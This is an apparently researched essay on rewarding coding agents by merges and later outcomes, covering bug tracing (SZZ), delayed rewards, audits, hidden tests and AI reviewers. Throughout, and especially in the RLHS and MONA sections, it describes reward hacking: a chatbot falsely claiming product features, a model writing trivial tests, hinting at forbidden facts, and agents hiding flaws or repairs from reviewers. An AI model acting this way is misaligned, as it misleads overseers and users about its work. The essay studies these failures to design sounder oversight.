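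The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require the explicit agreement of any developer involved in an experiment. Developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but intentionally flawed ones are "not consented to". According to the guidelines, such patches can waste time, damage morale, reduce trust in the contributor's whole organisation, and may let flawed software reach users. Those users had no part in the review, so a maintainer's consent would not be enough unless the flaw was certain to be removed.

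A company that trains on merges from public projects therefore cannot measure those projects' false-accept rates by secretly submitting bugs. It can instead pay maintainers to review old pull requests, as METR did. Their verdicts would show how much of the merged code a careful reviewer accepts, but not how carefully maintainers normally review.

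## Can the reward wait for what happens after the merge?

If a reviewer merges the web shop's bad export fix, an agent that trains on merges can receive its reward the same day. Six weeks later, an accountant may notice that the export doesn't match the bank statement, and a developer will have to repair the code. With a delayed-outcome reward, the trainer holds the reward back until the code has been in use for a while, or corrects it when such problems appear.

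Delaying the reward until after the merge requires no planted bugs, so a company could do it even for public projects whose maintainers have not agreed to be tested. It also makes the reward depend less on how closely the reviewer read the change. But somebody still has to notice the flaw, and the trainer has to connect it to the right pull request.

### Tracing trouble back to a pull request

A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is the easiest outcome to trace. Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, writes a message identifying the commit (the saved change) being undone. But developers often repair bad code with a new change instead. Kraishan, who searched for revert messages, acknowledges that this method misses "silent rewrites".

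An incident, such as an outage or lost data, is stronger evidence that something was wrong. Teams usually investigate serious incidents and may identify the change responsible. But most merges never cause an incident, so a reward based only on incidents would be the same for nearly all of an agent's work.

Code survival, the share of added lines still present after a set time, can be measured for every merge. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed 24% of the lines written by supervised assistants such as Copilot, 35% of those written by humans and 38% of those written by Devin. Only about a third of these changes were bug fixes, and most were ordinary development.

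The result also depends on whether one counts lines or pull requests. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. In this project, 91% of the added lines are changed, but only 1% of the pull requests are.

Follow-up bug fixes are closer to what a trainer wants to measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for them after 4,505 merged agent pull requests in popular projects. A candidate was any later pull request that had a bug-fix label, merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. The study found a candidate for 22.9% of the merges. People and an AI judge then checked whether each candidate repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced, and confirmed this for 4.5% of the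 merges. A trainer who relied on the label and the shared file would therefore have wrongly blamed the earlier pull request about four times out of five.

Even the label "bug fix" is unreliable if a program assigns it by searching for words like "fix". Rahman and colleagues found that such keyword rules agreed with people's judgements with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people.

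#### How SZZ finds the change that caused a bug

To trace a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug, researchers usually use SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It takes the lines that the fix changed or deleted and flags the last commits that touched them before the fix as possible sources of the bug. If a developer repairs the shop's export by replacing the lines that skip customers, SZZ will flag the agent's commit that added those lines.

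If someone reindented those lines in the meantime, the basic version identifies the reindenting as the cause. If the agent forgot to handle refunds and the repair only adds new lines, there is no old line to look up. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSZZ* that 17% of bug fixes in a Linux kernel dataset only added lines. In another 7%, the cause was in a different file from the fix.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) tested several versions of SZZ on 1,115 bug fixes whose developers had named the commit that caused the bug. Lyu and colleagues replaced SZZ's fixed procedure with a language model that can search a project's history, costing about one cent per fix. In the table, precision is the share of commits flagged by the method that caused the bug, and recall is the share of bug-causing commits that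 the method found.

| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | Rosa and colleagues' fixes | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Most precise older version | Rosa and colleagues' fixes | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Basic SZZ | Linux kernel | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| AgentSZZ | Linux kernel | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| AgentSZZ | Apache projects | 0.72 | 0.45 |

So even the newest method would penalise some harmless changes and let many that caused faults keep their reward. It can also find causes that emerge very late. In one case, it traced a fault in a Linux storage driver to a change made in another file four years earlier.

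### Ratings before and after the outcome

The best direct evidence that later feedback improves training comes from shopping advice and similar tasks rather than code. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the model could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them, and then bought one or left.

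Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest price of any suitable product. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the training ratings.

When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating, satisfaction and utility both rose.

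Liang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of what each rating averages over:

immediate rating: E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

later rating: E[U(s)], with s drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

Here U is the customer's utility and s is the state of the world, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. A chatbot can raise the first quantity, but not the second, by changing what the customer believes, even if the model of the world is somewhat inaccurate. A merge is like an immediate rating because the reviewer has to predict how the code will behave, and the agent writes much of what the reviewer bases that prediction on.

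They then tried the trained shopping advisers on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both advisers, so a company that compared the two by immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

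The results may not carry over fully to code. The customer learned a single relevant fact after every purchase, but a flaw in merged code may stay hidden for months or forever. The experiment also simulated its outcomes during training, so nobody had to wait for them.

### What waiting gains

In the worked model, 74% of the changes that lenient reviewers merge are correct. Suppose that 40% of the flawed merges cause visible trouble within 30 days and 70% within 90 days, and that developers undo 5% of the correct ones within the first month for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan. Out of 100 merges, 70.3 correct and 15.6 flawed ones are left after 30 days. After 90 days, the number of correct ones is unchanged and 7.8 flawed ones are left.

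These invented numbers fit a simple curve in which 80% of flaws surface eventually, half of them within 30 days:

share surfaced by day t = 0.8 · (1 − 2^(−t/30)).

The last row of the table extends the curve to 180 days. The last column applies if the company releases a new version of the agent every five hours, as Cursor can.

| Time since merge | Flaws that have surfaced | Merges left | Share of these that are correct | New versions meanwhile |
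|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0% | 100 | 74% | 0 |
| 30 days | 40% | 86 | 82% | 144 |
| 90 days | 70% | 78 | 90% | 432 |
| 180 days | 79% | 76 | 93% | 864 |

The first three months of waiting bring most of the improvement. Two thirds of the flaws remaining then will never surface, so waiting longer helps much less.

Waiting also widens the gap in reward between correct and flawed work. If the agent is rewarded only for merges still in place after 90 days, a correct change earns the reward 92% of the time and a flawed one 15% of the time. That gap is 0.77, compared with 0.47 when the reward is based on the same reviewers' merge decisions and 0.70 under strict review. If flaws surfaced this often, a 90-day wait would more than make up for the reviewers' leniency.

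The waiting time can decide which policy the agent learns. On the day of the merge, lenient reviewers give polished work an expected reward of 0.90 and careful work 0.78. If flaws of both kinds surface at the same rate, polished work is still slightly ahead after 30 days, 0.70 to 0.67. The order changes once about half of the flaws have surfaced, and after 90 days careful work leads 0.61 to 0.55.

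Tracing errors reduce the gain. If all the flaws in the example surface through bug fixes, and every merge wrongly blamed for one is a correct merge by the agent, tracing with AgentSZZ's accuracy on the Linux kernel gives a correct share of about 84% after 90 days instead of 90%. With basic SZZ and the error rates Rosa and colleagues found, it is 79%.

Flaws may also surface much less often than in the example, where about 10 of every 100 merges reveal a flaw within a month. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix for only 4.5 of every 100 merges. Perhaps far fewer merges in those projects were flawed, and their search would miss repairs outside their dataset. But if 26% of merges were flawed and only 4.5 of every 100 were found to be flawed within a month, excluding those would raise the share of correct merges only from 74% to 77%.

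### Old data, shared blame and unfinished observation

After a 90-day wait, the reward applies to an attempt by a model that is 432 versions old. Cursor keeps its cycle short to avoid training on old data. In principle, a trainer can correct for age by weighting each old attempt by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the old model, but this quickly stops working as attempts get longer. If an attempt has 2,000 tokens and the current model finds each of them 1% less likely, the attempt is about two billionths as likely as before, so it has almost no influence on training.

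Another difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which action earned the reward. A pull request may change 300 lines, of which only three caused a bug, yet a single penalty discourages all 300. The SZZ algorithm can narrow the penalty to the lines that the bug fix replaced, but it cannot help much when the bug appears only when two changes are combined.

Some of the code in a merged pull request credited to an agent may not be the agent's. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that a dataset attributed to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had written everything substantive in 6%. The rest were unclear. A company that trains its own agent can keep better records of who wrote what up to the merge, but people and other agents will edit the same files afterwards.

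A separate problem is that recent merges look good partly because their flaws have not had time to surface. In the example, 14% of merges run into trouble within 30 days and 22% within 90. A team that compared last month's merges with those from three months ago would think the agent had improved, even if nothing had changed.

#### Remedies from advertising

Advertisers face a similar delay, since a person may click on an ad today and buy the product next week. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, point out that the training data counts such a click as a failure until the purchase happens. Code has the opposite error, because a flawed merge counts as a success until somebody finds the flaw.

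*Follow the Prophet* (2021) summarises several remedies, including modelling the delay itself. Chapelle's version assumes that delays follow an exponential curve, as in the example above. On that curve, half of the flaws that will ever surface do so within 30 days, so a trainer could count each flaw found by then twice. Yasui and Fujita's correction also weights some examples more than others.

Another remedy is to provisionally label every click a failure right away, then add a corrected copy if a purchase follows. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to reward every merge immediately and send a penalty later if the merge turns out to be bad. The agent would get fresh feedback, but training would already have reinforced the mistake for weeks by the time the penalty arrived.

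Delay is also a problem in advertising, where *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) treats even a one-day wait as too long to keep the data fresh. But advertisers have an advantage over someone training a coding agent, because a model that predicts purchases doesn't influence how long customers take to decide, while a coding agent does influence how long its flaws stay hidden. If training favours flaws that surface slowly, the old delay curve will make the agent look better than it is.

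#### Early signs that stand in for later ones

Economists use surrogate outcomes when the result they care about is years away. To judge how a job-training programme affects earnings over a decade, they might measure employment in the first two years and use older data to predict later earnings. This requires the programme to affect later earnings only through the early measures (Y ⊥ W | S, where Y is the long-run outcome, W the programme and S the surrogates). It also requires the relationship between early and late results in the older data to still hold.

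A trainer could use old merges to train a model that predicts 90-day outcomes from the first week's error reports, edits and fixes. That model could then score the current agent's work after seven days instead of 90, or after about 34 new versions of the agent instead of 432. The first week is fairly informative, since half of the merges that had a fix within 30 days in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data had it within seven.

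Signals available at merge time are much weaker. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found them nearly identical whether or not a merge later needed a fix. Within a project, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix.

That link would probably not last if it became part of a reward. An agent could combine its commits into one before submitting them, which would improve the predicted outcome without improving the code. The economists' condition would then fail, because training would have changed the early sign but not the outcome.

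### Simulating the months after a merge

No known published work has trained a coding agent on reverts, later bug fixes or incidents. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for fixing reported problems and would add other signals, such as learned preference scores or similarity to a known solution, only as supplements. The reward designs in *The Verification Horizon* use tests, judges that try out web pages, users' reactions, and an agent that inspects the finished code.

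Two existing measures track whether an agent's code is kept, but neither covers the months after a merge. Cursor measures whether its agent's edits stay in the codebase, and Wang and colleagues trained their critic on the share of an agent's lines that remained when a pull request merged.

Two recent benchmarks suggest that trainers could save time by simulating those months, as Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) has agents do a series of maintenance tasks on the same project. For each later task, it compares the agent's result when starting from its own earlier code with its result when starting from the developers' code. It makes 1,996 such comparisons. In one case, the agent solved the next task from the developers' version but failed from its own because it had reused its earlier faulty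 logic. A trainer could turn the difference between the two results into a penalty for the earlier change.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests agents on programs whose requirements change as the work goes on. Of 642 groups of requirements that the agents had met at one stage, 569 (88.6%) still passed at every later check. The other 73 would have earned a full reward from a test at the time, but failed a later check.

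Simulations of this kind could reveal failures long before a real project would, and would leave no doubt about whose code caused them. But they reveal only the problems that the later tasks and tests cover. If some of the shop's customers were missing, a simulation would not detect it unless someone had written a test that counts them.

The agent also must not see later commits, which may contain the solution, so the Qwen Team removes them from its training projects. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the agent still searched the project's history in 21% of its attempts, although those attempts were slightly less successful than average.

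### Code that lasts for the wrong reasons

A reward for lasting code can favour code that nobody uses. If the agent adds a feature that no customer opens, nobody will report its bugs or change its code. Code can also last because developers are afraid to touch it. A tangled function that seems to work may stay for years while a clear one next to it gets regular improvements. No study appears to have measured how much code lasts for either reason.

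Some indirect evidence supports this. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent-written code somebody would later modify. A model given only each file's size and recent history scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, while one given the code scored 0.70. Whether code lasts therefore depends heavily on where it is. An agent rewarded for survival could learn to put new code in files that rarely change, or to write its own copy of a function instead of improving a shared one.

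Dividing churn by size creates another loophole, because an agent trained on this measure could improve its score by padding its changes. Kraishan measured churn as the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people. The difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible.

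The agent may also influence whether a fix appears. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work came from the agent that did the original work. If each fix cancelled the agent's earlier reward, training could teach it to repair fewer of its own mistakes or to hide repairs inside new features.

Silent defects are harder to deal with than any of these. The comparison of careful and polished work assumed that 70% of both kinds of flaw surface within 90 days. If fewer than about 58% of the polished policy's flaws surface in that time, polished work again earns more. Polish makes flaws harder for reviewers to spot, and users will also struggle to spot some of them, such as the skipped customers. A delayed reward usefully teaches the agent to avoid noticeable failures, but it gives unnoticed ones the same reward as correct code.

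#### Do lenient teams also report fewer bugs?

A team that approves code without reading it may also be slow to investigate complaints. If lenient teams found only 35% of their flawed merges within 90 days instead of 70%, a flawed change would keep its reward about 33% of the time rather than 15%. Delaying the reward would then be less effective in lenient teams, which need the delay most. This might be one reason reverts stayed flat at the company that doubled its output, although better code would also explain it.

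The available evidence is consistent with flaws in agents' code coming to light after the merge even without review. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for a year. Where the share of merges without review was 10 percentage points higher, a project's agent-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to its human-written ones. Less review thus went with more later work on agents' code.

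But lines also change for reasons other than bugs, and projects that skip review differ in other ways, such as how fast they develop. The finding makes it less likely that lenient projects leave bad code in place, although it doesn't show that they find as large a share of their flaws as strict projects do.

### When the agent can influence its own future

Delayed rewards give an agent a reason to influence what happens between finishing its work and being rewarded. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for how well a project does over three months. The agent could simplify the project's error reporting, which might look like a harmless cleanup, and then submit code whose failures nobody would see. Neither step would earn much reward alone. Researchers call this multi-step reward hacking.

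*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same correct answer. Its programs passed these tests easily and the measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

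Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where γ is a discount on later rewards and approvalᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in future. The agent gains nothing from a trivial test that makes the next step easier, unless the overseer thinks the test is a good idea. With exactly the same scores for tests and programs, the MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

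The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model, which was already good at such problems, to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring.

RLHS (Liang and colleagues) recommends that evaluators see what happened before they give a rating, while MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) recommends basing approval only on whether a step seems good in advance. In one MONA task, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing a particular fact about the applicant. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the loan decision that a second, fixed model made from the summary. This made approval depend on an outcome, so hacking returned, and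 the first model learned to hint at the forbidden fact through its tone.

For lenient code review, the choice depends on whether a hack takes one step or several. A pull request that hides its flaw behind a confident description is a one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent one-step hacks, and give flattery in chatbots as an example. Feedback after the outcome can help with such hacks if the flaw surfaces. MONA is more relevant to an agent that weakens a project's tests or error reports in one pull request to benefit a later one.

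A trainer can get part of this protection and still train on outcomes by rewarding each pull request only for its own outcome. The agent would then gain nothing from making its future work easier to pass, but it could still hide errors within the same pull request.

MONA also depends on the kind of judgement that may be getting worse. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that its action will turn out well. If the lenient reviewers in the worked model gave the approval and judged usefulness the way they judge merges, polished work would again get a higher reward than careful work.

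## What can correct the reward before outcomes arrive?

A trainer who can't wait three months for bug reports can try to correct the merge reward by adjusting for the reviewers' known error rates, auditing a random sample of changes, adding evidence that does not come from the reviewers, or having AI systems review the code too.

The table shows these corrections applied to the lenient reviewers in the worked model, who merge 97% of correct changes, 50% of the careful agent's flawed changes and 85% of the polished agent's flawed changes. The careful agent gets 60% of its changes right and the polished agent 45%, so a correction works if it gives the careful agent a higher reward than the polished agent.

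| Reward | Assumption | Careful | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge alone | None | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled merge | Old error rates (0.90 and 0.20) still hold | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Rescaled merge | Current rates, known separately for each policy | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Merge corrected by random audits | Auditors make no mistakes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Merge and hidden tests | Tests pass 90% of correct and 40% of flawed changes | 0.60 | 0.58 |
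| Merge after AI review | AI catches a third of the flaws people would merge | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Merge after AI review | AI catches two thirds of them | 0.65 | 0.59 |

### Rescaling the reward

The formula that corrects the merge rate also works on single rewards. If the trainer knows a and f, it can replace each reward r with

r′ = (r − f)/(a − f).

Strict reviewers merge 90% of correct changes and 20% of flawed ones. With these rates, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a merge and −0.29 for a rejection. Correct changes then earn 1 on average and flawed ones 0, as they would with a perfect reviewer.

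As with the merge rate, out-of-date error rates make the correction inaccurate. If the trainer still uses 0.90 and 0.20 after review has become lenient, a flawed polished change receives an average reward of 0.93, almost as much as correct work should. Updating the rates using only the careful agent's changes still leaves polished work with the higher reward, 0.86 to 0.60.

Rescaling every reward in the same way also cannot change which policy earns more, because it only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number. Many training methods subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction completely. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers therefore apply their corrections after this step. To put careful work ahead, the trainer needs a separate f for polished work, and therefore a way to recognise polish. Separate rates for different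 projects or months are easier to use, since the trainer knows which project and month each merge came from.

Experiments with automatic checkers show modest gains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of labelled answers and assumes that all incorrect answers are equally likely to pass. Gupta and Joshi report that this approach gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. A second method estimates only how often the checker rejects correct answers, by having a small model recheck about 10% of its rejections. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker was rejecting correct answers because of their format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

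Even with the true error rates, the second method failed when the wrong labels matched mistakes the model tended to make. This suggests it could also fail in code review, where the flaws that get merged are the agent's own. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method on false accepts that a model can learn to trigger.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit is a slow, careful second check, perhaps by a senior developer who has time to run the code. The trainer picks a random share q of changes for auditing and sets the reward to

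merge, if nobody audits the change

merge + (audit − merge)/q, if somebody does,

where each verdict is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

Suppose the audit probability q is 0.10 and reviewers merge a flawed change. Without an audit, which is the case 90% of the time, the agent earns 1. With an audit, the auditor rejects the change and the agent earns 1 + (0 − 1)/0.10 = −9. The average reward is 0. If reviewers wrongly reject a correct change, the agent earns 0 without an audit and 10 with one, for an average of 1.

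The average reward equals the auditor's verdict whatever the reviewers do, so the trainer doesn't need to know a or f, and the correction keeps working if reviewers become more lenient. To run fewer audits, a team could check only merged changes. The reward for flawed merges would still average zero, but correct changes that reviewers reject would get no reward.

The division by q is essential because if an audited flawed merge just earned 0, the average reward for flawed merges would still be 0.90. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar, using a perfect checker on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that with the perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but that preventing collapse required using it on every second step. No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent with the weighted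 version.

#### The price of rare audits

A reward that is usually 1 but occasionally −9 makes training noisy. Its variance is

p(1 − p) + d(1 − q)/q,

where d is the share of changes on which the reviewer and the auditor disagree. For the careful agent under lenient review, d is 0.22 and the variance is 2.2, compared with 0.24 if auditors checked everything. The trainer would need about nine times as many pull requests to get equally precise updates.

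Training only on the audited tenth would take ten times as many merges as auditing every one, so the lenient reviewers' decisions do very little to reduce that number. Using strict reviewers' decisions instead would reduce it to about six times. With the polished agent under lenient review, it rises to about 18 times, so the unaudited merges add more noise than information and the trainer would do better to ignore them.

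Capping the penalty at −1 could help keep updates stable, but flawed merges would then earn 0.80 on average, so training would still reward them.

Each live task allows only one attempt, which adds to the noise, and the trainer may need a second model to predict the expected reward, as *Li²SAO* explains. In its experiments on agents that use tools, where the rewards included no occasional −9, this second model was at first worse than guessing the average and took about 36 training steps to catch up.

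#### Who audits the auditors?

The correction replaces the reviewers' errors with the auditors'. If auditors accept all correct work but miss 10% of the careful agent's flaws, they must catch at least 65% of the polished agent's flaws, or the reward will again favor polish. A developer who spends an hour running the code might catch that many, but one who reads the same confident description and then skims the changes probably won't, and could also grow lenient over time. Planting known flaws in the audited work would show how many the auditors miss.

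The agent must also not be able to predict which changes will be audited. If audits cover only certain projects, it could learn to work carefully in those and submit changes that only look good in the others. The safest time to draw the sample is after the agent has submitted its work.

### Tests and other evidence the reviewer does not control

Hidden tests are tests that the agent can neither read nor edit. If a change earns a reward only when a reviewer merges it and the hidden tests pass, a flaw has to get past both.

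With the table's invented pass rates, flawed careful changes earn a reward 20% of the time instead of 50%. The gap between correct and flawed careful work widens from 0.47 to 0.67, close to the 0.70 under strict review. But careful work only narrowly beats polished work, 0.60 to 0.58, and it falls behind again if the tests pass more than about 45% of the polished agent's flawed changes. This could easily happen. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on a shallow check produced flawed programs that also passed tests it had never seen.

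#### How good are the tests?

Even carefully checked tests contain many mistakes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

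Most of these tests were too demanding. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Others checked for features that were not in the description. Using such tests as rewards would penalise correct work.

METR found far fewer wrong rejections in the same benchmark. Maintainers checked 31 patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work in only one problem. At least part of the difference comes from the samples, since OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing.

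OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem. An AI-assisted audit did so for only 4.1%. AI auditors may therefore undercount the errors that make a reward lenient.

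A deliberate search finds more incorrect patches that pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training may also find such patches, though it searches less deliberately.

Language models can help write better tests, but those tests need to be checked. In the same attacker study, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models wrongly rejected the known correct patch. A pipeline that ran each repair before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

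The tests also have to stay out of the training data. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the reference fix or details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. New pull requests avoid this at first, but public projects eventually publish their tests.

#### Static analysis and repeated measurements

Static analysis, such as the SonarQube scan of merged bug fixes, is practical to run on every change, but it checks for errors in how code is written and would probably miss the web shop's skipped customers.

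A trainer can also repeat any measurement an agent cites and withhold the reward if the result doesn't replicate. *Merged, Not Measured* found that 9 of 30 merged performance fixes brought no significant gain or made performance worse, so this check would have changed many rewards. An agent could avoid the check by citing fewer measurements, so the trainer would have to require one for every performance fix.

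### AI reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, presents CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer that OpenAI built in 2024 to help people find errors in code written by a language model.

AI review is now routine. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site. GitHub (2026) has since extended its automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own Copilot cloud agent. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that over half of the pull requests reviewed by bots had no human activity after the bot's review.

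#### How many bugs do they catch?

In October 2026, Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, introduced a GitHub benchmark for AI reviewers, built from representative pull requests. GitHub then used it to redesign Copilot's reviews so that several AI reviewers read each change independently. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, gives these results from GitHub's tests:

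| Tier | AI reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, filtered by vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub sells these reviews, and it tested Max only on changes inside GitHub and Microsoft, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

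Other researchers report lower rates. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) took bugs from the SWE-bench collection, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI systems to review that pull request. The best system found about a third of the bugs. This test is arguably a closer match for lenient review, because human reviewers had let these bugs through. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did better, finding 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed.

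Suppose an AI reviewer never blocks correct work and, for both careful and polished work, blocks the same share of the flaws that people would otherwise merge. In the worked model, careful work earns more reward than polished work once that share exceeds about 46%. A reviewer that catches 64% of these flaws therefore corrects the agent's incentive, but one that catches a third does not.

Real AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In GitHub's tests, 75% of comments from the best-performing tier, Balanced, pointed to real issues. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. If false alarms block merges, the true-accept rate falls.

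One remedy is to make the reviewer prove its objection. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained an AI judge on programs, 85% of which were unacceptable. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge could do well by guessing "unacceptable". Its reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The trainers then gave it little reward for a correct rejection unless it produced an input that made the program fail. For the web shop, such an input might be an order from Zoë that is missing from the export.

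#### Do the author and the reviewer miss the same bugs?

If AI reviewers made independent mistakes, adding more of them would soon catch nearly everything. As 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, explains, n independent reviewers who each catch a share p of bugs together catch

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If independent reviewers each catch 60% of issues (p = 0.60), two catch 84% and three catch 94%. In practice, the benefit of running the same model again fades after the third run, because it keeps missing the same kinds of bugs. Eight independent reviewers who each caught 30% of issues would together catch 94%, but GitHub's eight reviewers caught an estimated 67%. Part of that gap may be because the reviewer that checks their findings discarded some real ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent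 votes.

Reviewing with more than one model helps somewhat. At $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup with one model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. The Claude sessions therefore shared some blind spots. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

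Capability clearly matters in the results of *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two models reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code, and could rewrite the solutions.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

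GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's better solutions, it broke more of them than it fixed. The tasks were short puzzles, and a reviewer that only comments cannot break code directly, but a weak reviewer's objections could still reduce the agent's reward for correct code.

#### Does the agent learn to please the AI reviewer?

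An agent rewarded for passing an AI review has the same incentive as one rewarded for passing a human review. It may also get more practice, since GitHub designed its Lite tier for checks during development. If the agent can request reviews before submitting, it could keep revising until the comments stop. Many revisions would be real fixes, but others might only make a flaw harder for the reviewing model to detect.

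In earlier experiments with AI judges, pass rates rose without any gain in correctness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it.

Trainers can also retrain a judge on the meaningless tokens that fooled it. In another study, this prevented all eight collapses that such tokens had caused, but a new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi say nobody has yet tested whether combining several judges helps during training. GitHub's better detection rates may therefore not carry over to a reward.

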